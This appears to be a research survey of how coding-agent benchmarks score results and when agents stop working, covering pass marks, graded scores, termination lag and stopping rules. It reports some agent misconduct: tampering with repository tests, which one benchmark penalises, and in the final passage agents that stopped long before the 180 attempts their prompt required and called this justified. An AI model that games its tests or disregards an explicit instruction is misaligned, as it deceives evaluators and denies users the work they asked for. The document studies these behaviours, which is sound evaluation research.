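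In FrontierCS 2, the leading agent depends on the budget. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads when very little money is spent per run, although its actual costs may be higher than recorded, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads at the largest budgets. A ranking at a single budget therefore mixes how good an agent's work eventually becomes with how quickly and cheaply it gets there.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What a result is compared with | Feedback during the run | Time per task |
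|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 40 | human contestants' ranks | scores on public inputs | 4 hours in the revision experiment |
| FrontierCS, at launch | 156 | usually a baseline and an expert's solution | none | one answer |
| FrontierCS 2 | 48 | the paper's original code | development score for each patch, up to a cap | 5 hours |
| EdgeBench | 134 | each task's own scoring rules | scores or diagnostics after submissions | at least 12 hours |

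### Why a better score can still fail

The main result in FrontierCS 2 is the pass rate, even though almost everything the benchmark measures is a matter of degree. The designers set the thresholds for each task by measuring the authors' code. A run passes only if its final patch meets the threshold for every metric on every held-out workload. For SVG-EAR, this means that on every held-out video clip, the patch may take at most 0.96 times as long as the authors' code and must stay within narrow limits on three measures of image quality.

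Mang and colleagues ran 12 agents once on each FrontierCS 2 task. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of its 48 runs (58%), and every other agent passed fewer than half. With so few tasks, chance alone gives the 58% a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between agents are weak evidence that one is better.

No agent passed any of 16 tasks. These tasks may be very hard, or some of their thresholds may be impossible to meet, like the 5-hour limit in the scheduling example. The authors' code doesn't show that a pass is possible, because passing requires beating that code.

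Each run also receives a final score from 0 to 100, and most runs with a higher final score than the authors' code still fail. The scoring formula for one task shows how this happens. The task is to compress the memory that a language model keeps of an article, so that the model can still answer questions about it. For each article, the score is

share of questions answered correctly × (0.75 + 0.25e)

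where e depends on how fast the compression is. If an agent's program is as fast as the authors' code, e is 0.5, and if it is ten times as fast, e is about 0.67. (A larger compressed memory lowers e, which this example ignores.)

Suppose the authors' code leads to 80% correct answers and scores 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70. An agent's program that is ten times as fast but leads to only 78% correct answers scores higher, at 0.78 × 0.917 = 0.715. If a pass requires at least 80% correct answers, the agent's program fails, so the agent can't trade accuracy for speed as it can under the score.

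Adding conditions also makes a task harder to pass. Suppose a task has three metrics and four held-out workloads, and a patch has a 95% chance of meeting each of the 12 conditions. If the chances were independent, the patch would meet all 12 only 54% of the time. They are usually related, since a patch that is fast on one workload is likely to be fast on the next, but one unusual workload can still make the patch fail.

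For example, on the SVG-EAR task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept SVG-EAR's general method, but regularly measured the error of the estimates and chose the setting that needed the least computation while keeping this error below a limit. Its program was faster than SVG-EAR's on every clip and, on average, produced videos closer to those from the full calculation. It still failed because two clips missed an image-quality requirement, and no other agent passed the task. On other tasks, some runs pass with a final score equal to or below the reference's, because they meet every threshold but gain little on the quantities that determine the score.

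### An idea that neither number recorded

One FrontierCS 2 task concerns private information retrieval, which lets someone read a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it was. In a scheme called QuarterPIR, the user's program (the client) first builds a compact summary of the database. Each lookup then takes one short request and one short reply, which contains the answer and one extra value for each group of database entries. The client needs only one of these extra values, to correct its summary after the previous lookup. But requesting that value alone would reveal where the previous lookup went, so QuarterPIR's server sends all of them.

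The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced these values with two checksums, numbers computed from all the values together. This works because the client has its own copy of the values and can identify the only two groups in which that copy can be wrong. Suppose the two uncertain values are x and y. After the client subtracts the contributions of the other values, the checksums might reduce to x + y = 7 and x + 2y = 10, so y is 3 and x is 4. The actual method uses a different kind of arithmetic, which some disk arrays also use to rebuild two failed disks. The client doesn't have to reveal which value it needed, and every reply becomes much shorter.

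Most agents passed this task, but no other passing run shortened the lookup by nearly as much. The pass rate counts all passing runs equally. The final score didn't reflect the larger saving either, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller one. Mang and colleagues discovered the checksums only by reading the patches.

A pass mark discards the size of an improvement, and a graded score can also hide it by combining it with other quantities. One task is to design a circuit that decides which network packet to send next, and its final score rewards speed but ignores circuit size. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with the fastest circuit. On the largest test case, its circuit was also the biggest of the three that passed, while Gemini 4 Argon's stayed close to the size of the task's original circuit. An engineer with limited space on a chip might prefer Gemini's design, but neither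 the pass mark nor the score shows the difference in size.

### What a pass mark gains and loses

A pass mark is useful even on a graded task. Each FrontierCS 2 task defines its own scale for the final score, so ten extra points may be a large improvement on one task and measurement noise on another, and an average across tasks has no clear meaning. A pass means much the same on every task, namely that the patch met every requirement set from published expert code. The pass mark also prevents an agent from earning a high score by sacrificing something a user needs, such as by making a database twice as fast on average but causing it to return wrong answers to one kind of query.

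The drawback of a pass rate is that GPT-6 Astra's near miss on SVG-EAR scores the same as a run that submitted nothing. If the next model fails on one clip instead of two, its pass rate will be the same.

Mang and colleagues recover part of this information with a statistical index. It estimates each agent's strength from the metrics on which its runs beat the reference code, and from how far its final scores lie above or below the reference scores. An agent whose strength equals a metric's difficulty has a 50% chance of beating the reference code on that metric in a typical run, and an agent ten points stronger has a 73% chance. The same agent's strength varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 20 points, so luck has a large effect. The index gives credit for partial success, but it would still miss the QuarterPIR idea because it uses the same metrics and scores.

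A pass mark also makes the objective closed-ended. An agent that has met every threshold in development still has some reason to continue, because it can't see the held-out workloads. If its patch takes 0.955 times as long as the authors' code on the development workloads, and the limit is 0.96, it could fail on a slightly different workload. Reducing the ratio to 0.90 makes a pass more likely, but this resembles the extra checking an agent does before hidden tests. Once the margin is comfortable, the agent has no reason under the pass rule to look for something like the two checksums.

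Some tasks in the original FrontierCS combine the two approaches. One is to build a database index that answers queries as fast as possible while keeping accuracy at 95% or more. The threshold protects accuracy, and the speed score can still reward improvement up to the benchmark's upper limit.

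## What pass/fail marks discard

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that when a benchmark no longer separates the best agents, the scoring is often at fault. Developers usually conclude that the tasks have become too easy and build a harder version. The paper rescored finished runs from eight benchmarks in several ways and found that a single pass/fail result per task was too coarse to separate agents with similar success rates. Pass/fail scoring also ignores anything an agent achieves beyond the pass mark, which matters most on open-ended tasks.

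### Ties on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a bug report or similar request from a real software project, with hidden tests. One task is worth 0.2 percentage points of an agent's score. In September 2024, the top ten agents' scores spanned 19.2 points. Two years later they spanned 3.6 points, and the largest gap between adjacent agents in the ranking was 1.4.

The significance of such a gap depends on how many tasks one agent passes and the other fails. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared neighbouring agents in the top 30. A typical pair had different results on 61 tasks, and the typical gap in their totals was one task. If two agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to pass any task on which their results differed, and one would have to win about 39 to 22 before chance became an unlikely explanation. None of the 29 neighbouring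 pairs came close to that split. At the observed rates of disagreement, it would take about 26,000 tasks to separate a typical pair near the top.

Removing tasks that every leading agent solves doesn't help distinguish agents that rank next to each other. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks on which the top 20 agents differed, the spread of scores among the top 30 grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. They still couldn't separate any neighbours, because the discarded tasks had never contributed to the comparison.

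The tests also pass some incorrect patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) used a language model to write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then to write new tests that catch them. One task changes how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be converted to text, but the original tests only used passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Across the top 30 agents, the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

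Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. Strengthened tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that their tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the original fix that a correct patch needn't share, and they revised those tests before reporting their results.

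Even small differences in these errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A passes 390 tasks and agent B passes 388. If better tests reject 18% of A's patches and 17% of B's, A falls to 320 passes and B to 322. In the real data, rejection rates vary by about 2 points between agents, while the scores of agents next to each other in the ranking are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

Dong and colleagues found that the corrected results reversed 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents that had a gap between their scores. But deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. So the better tests didn't reveal a more accurate order among neighbours, though they did help to identify the leading group, which shrank from 23 statistically tied agents to five.

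A graded score wouldn't solve this problem for ordinary bug repair, because there is usually no quantity to measure. None of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Dong and colleagues inspected compared a measurement with a threshold. More tasks, repeated runs and better tests would help, and so would grouping tied agents instead of publishing exact ranks.

### Where the missing information lies

On ALE-Bench, the collection of optimisation contests, average performance separates the top ten models into three tiers. Each tier consists of its best model and those the benchmark can't statistically distinguish from it. Dong and colleagues converted the same runs to pass/fail, counting a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten fell into a single tier.

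Giving partial credit only up to the median human's performance also produced one tier. Giving credit beyond the median restored all three tiers, but with only 40 problems, the evidence is solid for just two.

Raising the pass mark breaks some ties among the strongest models but leaves most models tied at zero. With the mark at the contest winner's score, the top ten models from 2026 onward split into two tiers, but 89% of models from before 2026 and 73% of later ones scored zero on every problem. A mark tuned to separate the earlier models left the later top ten tied. Using six marks per problem did separate the later models, and a continuous score can capture even finer differences.

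The results on other benchmarks are less one-sided:

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, official score | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, graded with credit beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster repositories) | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 4 | 3 |

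On MLE-bench, where the official score is pass/fail, a graded score made the ranking less clear because a few extreme results added noise. SWE-fficiency's official score is graded but separates the models worst of all, because it is a harmonic mean. Very low values dominate a harmonic mean, so failed tasks hide other differences between the models. A badly chosen average can therefore discard more information than a pass mark does.

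When most agents fall short of the pass mark, the useful information is in how far each one got. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four models earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three, which remained tied. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) reports that runs with a binary reward of 0 passed 52% to 66% of their test cases on average.

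### The clipped log-ratio score

Dong and colleagues propose a score based on ratios that gives credit for results both below and above a reference solution. Let J be a positive quantity for which higher is better, such as a program's speed. J_base is its value for a simple baseline, and J_ref is its value for a strong reference solution.

Changing the unit of measurement shouldn't change the score, so the score can depend only on the ratio x = J / J_base. Successive improvements should also add up. If one change doubles a program's speed and another triples it, the credit for the sixfold gain should equal the credit for doubling plus the credit for tripling:

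f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

The only continuous functions that satisfy this are f(x) = k log x. Choosing k = 1 / log(J_ref / J_base) gives the reference a score of 1. The final score also has a floor at 0 and an upper limit, or clip, at 3:

s = min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

A submission that fails the correctness check scores 0 however fast it is.

Suppose a program takes 16 seconds to run, an expert's version takes 8, and an agent passes if its version takes 8 seconds or less. Agent A's version takes 8 seconds and agent B's takes 4. Both pass, but dividing the log of each agent's speedup by the log of the expert's gives A a score of log 2 / log 2 = 1 and B a score of log 4 / log 2 = 2. The table also includes agent C, whose version takes 1 second, and a linear score, which divides the agent's increase in speed by the expert's.

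| Version | Running time | Speedup | Pass/fail | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 s | 1 | fail | 0 | 0 |
| Agent A | 8 s | 2 | pass | 1 | 1 |
| Agent B | 4 s | 4 | pass | 3 | 2 |
| Agent C | 1 s | 16 | pass | 15 | 3 |

Without the clip, C would score 4. A 2-second version already scores 3, so C gets no credit for halving the runtime again. The clip keeps a single task from dominating the average, which matters most when the reference barely improves on the baseline. If an expert made a program only 1.001 times as fast, an agent that doubled the program's speed would score about 693 without a clip. One such task would account for a third of the total score on SWE-fficiency.

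But the clip, like the upper limit in FrontierCS, gives the task an end point again, here at 2 seconds. Dong and colleagues regard frequent clipping as a sign that the reference is too weak and needs replacing. On ALE-Bench, only 4% of runs reached the clip. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), a contest in designing optimisation algorithms, uses a similar rule, giving 1 for matching the reference and at most 2.

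The choice of scale matters here, as it does for training rewards. A logarithmic score gives equal credit for cutting the time from 16 seconds to 8 and from 2 seconds to 1. Ratios make no sense for quantities without a natural zero, so Dong and colleagues use the linear score for those, with the same floor and clip.

They also freeze the baseline and reference, which they call anchors, and record the date, so that later versions of the benchmark can use the same scale. Since running times depend on the hardware, evaluators time both anchor programs again on the machine that runs the agent's program. If a new machine runs every program in the example twice as fast, agent B's version takes 2 seconds, the expert's takes 4 and the original takes 8, so B still scores 2. A percentile among current models is not stable in this way. On ALE-Bench, adding or removing models reversed the order of up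 to a third of the pairs in a percentile ranking.

### The Terminal-Bench re-run

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks for agents. In 18 of them, the test measures a quantity, compares it with a threshold and discards the measurement. For example, one task is to speed up a slow database query, and the test records only whether the new query is fast enough.

Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these tasks, changing the tests only so that they printed the measurement. Four models attempted each task three times, for 156 runs. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the number of passes, while GPT-5.3-Codex had a different number.

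The tied models produced very different results. On a portfolio-optimisation task, all their runs passed, but Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9, while the other two had a median of 1.3, about the same as the reference solution. On a task about recovering a machine-learning model, their median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60.

These differences on single tasks didn't produce a clear overall ranking. The graded comparison separated only one of the tied pairs, Opus 5 and Gemini, and only when it included failing runs. With three attempts per task, the evidence about individual tasks is stronger than that about which model is better overall.

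The re-run also doesn't show how the agents would have behaved under a different objective, because they worked on the original tasks, where beating the threshold by a wide margin earned no extra credit. Opus 5 may have kept improving its portfolio program after it was fast enough, or it may have chosen a fast method at the start. The other models might have caught up if they had been told that every further gain would earn credit.

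The ALE-Bench comparison has the reverse problem. Its models were working to raise a contest score, and the researchers applied the pass mark afterwards. If the models had been told that they only needed to match the median human's score, they might have stopped there, and a graded score would then have shown smaller differences above the mark. Re-scoring finished runs shows what a pass mark hides, but testing whether it changes how agents work requires new runs under different instructions.

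Pass/fail marks also omit how much a run costs. Six of the tied top ten entries on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard recorded token use, and their median use per run differed by a factor of 7.3. Dong and colleagues report cost separately, because subtracting it from the score would require setting a monetary value on quality.

### The case for pass marks

As FrontierCS 2 shows, a pass rate is easier to interpret than an average of graded scores. Even when every task measures speedup, the ranking can depend on the type of average. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a program optimisation benchmark, Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speedup, at 2.13, but GPT-6 Astra has the highest main score and most often reaches speedups of 1.25 and 2.

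An average speedup can also hide a slowdown on individual tests. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patch that makes one test 1,000 times as fast and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of 1,000 and 0.1 is 10, which looks like a large improvement, but the harmonic mean is only about 0.2. GSO therefore uses the harmonic mean within each task, and a patch must reach at least 95% of the expert's speed to pass.

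The clipped log-ratio doesn't fully prevent this. Because of its floor, a patch that makes a program ten times slower scores the same as one that changes nothing, and a large gain on another task can offset the slowdown. FrontierCS 2 rules out such trade-offs by requiring every metric to pass. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests agents on senior engineering work, also computes a graded reward but ranks models by a strict pass rule. Its stated reason is that one confident but unsupported claim can cast doubt on the rest of a colleague's report.

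Partial credit can include similar safeguards. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, failing an essential requirement caps the score, for example at 0.60, and tampering with the repository's tests reduces it to zero on some tasks. Dong and colleagues' correctness check has the same purpose, but it protects only the properties someone thought to check.

Measurement noise is a weaker argument for pass marks. Shetty and colleagues found that speedups varied between machines while pass rates did not, provided each task had enough computing resources. But they compared each patch with the expert's code on the same machine, and a graded score can use the same comparison. Noise doesn't change the pass/fail result for a patch far from the threshold, but even a small error can change it for a patch close by. If the threshold is 95% of the expert's speed, a 2% timing error doesn't affect the result for a patch at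 150%, but can make a patch at 96% fail.

When *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) re-ran GSO's expert solutions, 13 of the 102 failed because of timing variation. By contrast, *SWE-fficiency* (2025) reports that its graded speedup ratio varied by less than 0.5% between evaluations.

A benchmark can give agents an open-ended instruction and still report results as pass or fail. GSO's prompt is to optimise the running time of a test script. It doesn't mention the 95% threshold for passing, so the agent has no stated point at which to stop.

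## When agents stop on pass/fail tasks

An agent repairing a bug can't tell when its patch first passes the hidden tests, and the final result doesn't show it either. An agent that writes a correct patch at step 10 gets the same pass whether it submits the patch then or at step 50. To learn when an agent could have stopped, researchers have to run the hidden tests on its intermediate patches.

### Finding the first correct patch

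Cim and colleagues placed a small program between the harness and the model. It saved a copy of the current patch before each new request reached the model. After the run, the researchers applied the hidden tests to every distinct patch. The agent never received the results, so the measurement didn't affect its behaviour.

If a patch first passes the hidden tests at step F and the run ends at step S, the termination lag is S − F. The normalised lag, (S − F)/S, is the share of the run that comes after the first correct patch. For example, if an agent makes the correct edit at step 10, then spends 40 steps rerunning tests, reading the code that calls the edited function and reviewing its changes, the run ends at step 50. The lag is 40 steps and the normalised lag is 80%.

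If the agent breaks the patch at step 30 and repairs it at step 35, both numbers stay the same, because F marks only the first success. If it never repairs the patch, the run fails, and the published lags exclude it because they cover only runs that end with a correct patch.

Yang and colleagues used a second method for many of their runs. They executed an agent's recorded commands again in a sandbox, without calling the model, and saved the patch after each command. The final patch matched the original in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, counting runs where they had saved the patches live. (A matching final patch doesn't prove that every intermediate patch matched too.)

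Saved patches also let researchers test stopping rules without running the agent again. A stopping rule doesn't change what the agent did before the rule triggers, so researchers can look up the patch it would have submitted and compare that with the agent's final submission. Because both results come from the same run, luck affects the comparison much less. Yang and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point change in the success rate takes 56 tasks this way and 1,184 with separate runs, more than twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

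### Early fixes and late stops

Cim and colleagues tested five models in two harnesses. They used SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks in nine programming languages), and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The first and last columns of the table cover all runs that reached a correct patch, and the middle two cover only those that also ended with one.

| Model and dataset | First edit already correct | Median steps after the first correct patch | Median share of the run | Ended with a wrong patch |
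|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 82% | 16 | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 66% | 18 | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 70% | 57 | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48% | 56 | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 80% | 6 | 36% | 4% |

The first column covers only runs that reached a correct patch. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so its first edit was correct on only about 36% of all tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, Seed-OSS's first edit was correct in 38% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the lowest figure in the study.

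A typical successful run of Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified begins with a long investigation. The first edit comes at about step 30 and is usually right, and the run ends at about step 48. (These are medians over many runs, which is why their difference isn't exactly the median lag of 16.)

Claude Haiku 5.5 spends a median of 54% of its successful runs on work after the first correct patch. That is almost as large a share as Laguna's, but it amounts to only 10 steps, compared with Laguna's 57. Changing the harness mattered less than changing the model. In mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness, Qwen3-Coder's lag after the first correct patch was 12 steps, or 37% of the run.

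Agents spend 48–63% of the later steps on verification, such as running tests, writing new checks and building the project, and another 15–29% on reading files and searching the code. Further edits to the source make up 2–6% of these steps, except for Seed-OSS, at 19%. Later steps also tend to use more tokens, because the harness resends a longer record each time. On SWE-bench Verified, the text sent to Laguna grows by a median of 78% between its first correct patch and the end of the run.

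Even rare edits can break a correct patch. Laguna later broke its patch in 39% of the SWE-bench Multilingual runs where it had reached a correct one. It fixed the patch again in about four out of five of these cases, and the rest make up the 8% in the table.

Stopping every successful run at its first correct patch would have cut a median of 35–60% of the steps for Qwen3-Coder and Laguna without losing any solved tasks. But identifying that patch would require the hidden tests. Cim and colleagues also ran each task only once, and they counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests. Stronger tests reject about a fifth of such patches on SWE-bench Verified, as the previous section described, so some of the steps after the first passing patch may fix real faults that the official tests miss.

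### Stopping on the agent's own tests

Yang and colleagues asked how much an agent could save by using the evidence available to it. They searched about 6,000 runs of eight open models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified for self-tests, meaning commands that run the repository's own tests after the agent has changed the code.

In mini-SWE-agent, a self-test passes in 60% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs. The model then issues 18 more commands, which account for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of cases it submits the patch it already had. In SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness, a self-test passes in 90% of the same model's runs, and 66% of the cost of those runs comes after the pass.

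The researchers calculated the most that stopping at a passing self-test could save by imagining an observer who knows the hidden results. The observer stops each run at the first passing self-test whose patch is actually correct. If there is no such point and the run would fail anyway, the observer stops at the cheapest available point. This would save 57% of the cost for Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, 25% for the same model in mini-SWE-agent, and under 1% in the lowest case.

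The low figures don't mean that those models stop promptly. Qwen3-Coder, for example, ran recognisable repository tests only 34 times in 230 runs, because it mostly checks its work with its own scripts. A rule that requires a passing self-test therefore almost never applies to it, although Cim and colleagues found that over a third of its successful runs came after the first correct patch.

Without the hidden results, a stopping rule has to rely on what the agent sees. The simplest rule is to submit at the first passing self-test. A more cautious rule is to submit only after the same patch has passed twice. Suppose an agent's patch passes at step 20, then the agent edits the code and the new patch passes at step 26. Under the cautious rule, the agent doesn't submit yet, because the patch has changed. If it reruns the tests at step 29 without another edit and they pass, it submits the patch.

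On 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the cautious rule cut cost by 22.8% and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point. The researchers had decided before these runs to accept the rule's effect on quality only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 2 points. It did not, so non-inferiority (being no worse by more than the chosen margin) remains unproven.

An earlier version of the analysis had passed this test with no measured loss. The researchers then found that their scoring ignored changes the agent had staged for commit. It therefore treated some finished patches as empty and counted them as failures, which made running to the end look worse than it was.

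### Why the same rule costs more in one harness

An early stop matters only if the agent would later have changed the patch. Yang and colleagues therefore split the loss into three factors. For the cautious rule with Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, these were:

- the share of runs in which the rule applies, 88%
- the share of those runs in which the agent would have changed its patch afterwards, 40%
- the net share of these changes that turn a wrong patch into a right one, 8%

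Multiplying them gives 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.028, a loss of 2.8 points for a 54% saving. In mini-SWE-agent, later changes were about as useful, at 7%, but the agent made them in only 10% of the stopped runs. The loss averaged 0.3 points across all its runs.

The third factor, which corresponds to the balance of repairs and breakages in the stopping inequality, can be negative. After its tests had passed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it repaired. Stopping it at the first pass saved 19.0% of the cost and raised its measured success rate by 1.7 points.

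### Other rules imposed from outside

A harness can also cap the number of turns, which requires no judgement about the patch. Yang and colleagues capped runs at the 75th percentile of a model's usual length. This saved 13–21% of the cost but lowered the success rate by 8–16 points when a capped run counted as a failure. Submitting the current patch at the cap reduced the loss to at most 4.3 points. The rules based on self-tests usually lowered the success rate less while saving as much or more, since a cap applies whether or not the patch works.

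A separate model can judge when an agent should stop. The researchers gave a fresh copy of Qwen3.6-27B the bug report, the patch and the output of the passing test, and asked whether to submit. The copy was too cautious and sent back 160 of 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests. Its decisions saved 14.0% of the cost, while the rule of two passes saved 20.8% on the same runs. Both methods had the same small loss of quality.

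*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had the agent estimate its confidence after each edit and each test run, and stopped it once the estimate crossed a threshold. Cost fell by 19–55% across three agents, and the success rate never fell by more than 0.2 points. The agent also received a summary of how it had solved a similar bug before. Much of the saving probably came from these summaries, because the method identified a chance to stop early on only about 11% of tasks but cut cost by an average of 32%.

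These rules mainly shorten runs that have already produced a good patch, but stopping runs that never succeed could save nearly as much. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, an observer who could see the hidden results and stop a run at any step would save 75% of the cost. Of these 75 points, 39 come from stopping at the first correct patch and 36 from abandoning the 30% of runs that never reach one. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often persist even after their own evidence shows that they can't complete a task without outside help.

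Hopeless runs are hard to recognise before they end. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a small model that reads the record of a run and predicts failure. With a target of stopping at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6–20.4% of the tokens. For an agent that solves two thirds of its tasks, stopping 5% of the would-be successes would lower the success rate by about 3 percentage points. *StopLoss* (2026), which also trains agents to predict failure, warns that stopping runs early can lower the success rate unnoticed, so it reports wrongly ended runs alongside the savings.

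After a run is stopped, a new run can attempt the same task. In a more aggressive setting with a target error rate of 25%, *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* starts a new run after each alarm and offers the new agent the unfinished patch, which it may use or discard. The success rate of Qwen3.6-27B rose from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the old patch raised it only to 66.8%, so nearly all of the gain depended on offering the old patch.

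### Teaching an agent to stop

An agent can learn to apply a stopping rule itself. Yang and colleagues taught Qwen3.6-27B the rule of two passes in the fine-tuning described earlier, which cut its cost by 30%. They used 215 examples where the right next action was to submit and 896 where it was to continue as before. They based the labels only on test output that the agent had seen.

Three control experiments help explain the saving. Fine-tuning on the same runs without stopping examples raised the cost by 9%. When the stopping examples were placed at random earlier points, the model learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks. When they were placed at realistic times but not at a passing test, the model's success rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the model trained on the real rule. The saving therefore depended on linking the decision to stop with the evidence for it.

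The trained agent did not reproduce the rule perfectly, and it submitted without any passing test more often than before. Its success rate changed by between −3.1 and +1.2 points across the six training runs. Since fine-tuning changes everything the agent does, the researchers had to measure this effect with new runs, which was less precise than measuring the effect of an outside rule. In SWE-agent, the same training cut cost by 56.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.2 points, similar to the effect of the rule itself.

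### How much of the extra work is waste

How much of this work is wasted depends partly on how reliable the agent's own tests are. In the runs to which Yang and colleagues applied their rules, the hidden tests rejected about 30% of the patches that had passed a self-test. Even when the agent ran the same file or module that contained the hidden tests, 28% of the passing patches were wrong, because the agent's copy lacked the checks added for the repaired bug.

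In mini-SWE-agent, between 25% and 34% of the runs that passed a self-test did so with a wrong patch, and only 2–6% later reached a correct one. An agent with a 30% chance of being wrong has good reason to keep checking, but checking seldom fixed the patch, however long the agent continued.

SWE-agent gained more from working past its first passing self-test. Over 386 runs, this extra work turned 24 wrong patches into correct ones and broke 3 correct ones, a net gain of 21 solved runs, or 5.4 percentage points.

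Whether that gain is worth the extra tokens depends on the value of a solved task. Yang and colleagues calculated how many tokens each additional solved task takes when an agent waits for one more passing test before stopping. In SWE-agent, it took between 0.8 and 8.4 million tokens, counted at the price of ordinary input. An average run of the same model in mini-SWE-agent used about 175,000, so one more solved task took as many tokens as 5 to 48 runs. That may be worthwhile for a fault in a payment system but not for a misspelled menu item. On 178 of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, each further pass changed the success rate by at most 0.1 points, and stopping at the first pass was best at every price the researchers tried.

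Some of the checking is therefore a reasonable response to uncertainty, but agents could skip much of it with little loss of quality. Rerunning the same tests on the same patch adds almost no information, whereas testing an untried case might reveal a fault. Extra checks can also help the person who reviews the patch, a benefit that benchmark scores don't measure.

The long lags also fit the earlier calculation that a reward for correctness alone does not penalize harmless checking. But neither study examined how the models were trained, so they do not test that explanation.

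### Nineteen days on a closed-ended task

Bug repairs are usually short, but runs with a closed-ended objective can also be long. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluation organisation METR, requires an agent to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program on any input and read the documentation. One attempt at one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost 2,600 dollars.

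The objective is as closed-ended as fixing a bug, because the new program must exactly match the original's output on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. The best new versions of gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines for biologists, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they strictly failed the task. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to write its version, and Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

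Failed attempts typically pass at least 90% of the tests, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Of the 25 programs at launch, agents rebuilt 17 perfectly at least once and came within 1% of a perfect score on another four, according to results quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026).

The agent also gets much better evidence of whether it has finished than it does on a bug repair. Epoch AI provides a tool that scores the program on the visible tests without ending the run, and holds back an average of 34% of the tests. If the program fails 40 visible tests, the results show that the agent isn't done and which cases it should work on next. On a bug repair, an agent whose own tests all pass has no list of remaining failures.

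One 19-day run can't show how often agents persist for so long, and the size of the job explains much of its length. But it shows that a hard enough pass mark can keep an agent working for weeks. How long an agent keeps working depends on how far it is from passing and whether it can tell.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) sets a similar challenge but never shows the agent any of the tests. None of nine models fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. GPT 5.4 averaged only 16 model calls per task, with 1,000 steps and six hours available, so it probably ended most of these runs itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls on the same tasks. The lack of test feedback may explain some of the short runs, but the gap between the two shows that stopping habits can differ widely between models given the same objective and harness.

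## When agents stop on graded tasks

A graded score measures how good an agent's latest version is, but an agent that is allowed to end its own run has to guess how much better a version it could still find. The clearest evidence on how well agents guess comes from a set of machine-learning contests in which each agent had a stated number of attempts.

### 180 attempts

In *AGENTGA*, Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) ran the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on 16 past contests from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. In each contest, the agent had to write a program that predicts something, such as the sale price of a house, from a table of data. After each attempt, it received a development score, which measured the program's predictions on data held back from the training set. The prompt told the agent to run 180 attempts.

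Of the 16 agents, 14 stopped before using 90% of that allowance. Those 14 made a median of 22.5 scored attempts, an eighth of the number they had been asked for. All 14 had mentioned the allowance while planning, and 13 noted in a final check that they had attempts left. Eleven of those 13 said that the score had converged or that any further gains would be noise. One agent stopped after 29 attempts and called this "a justified early stop".

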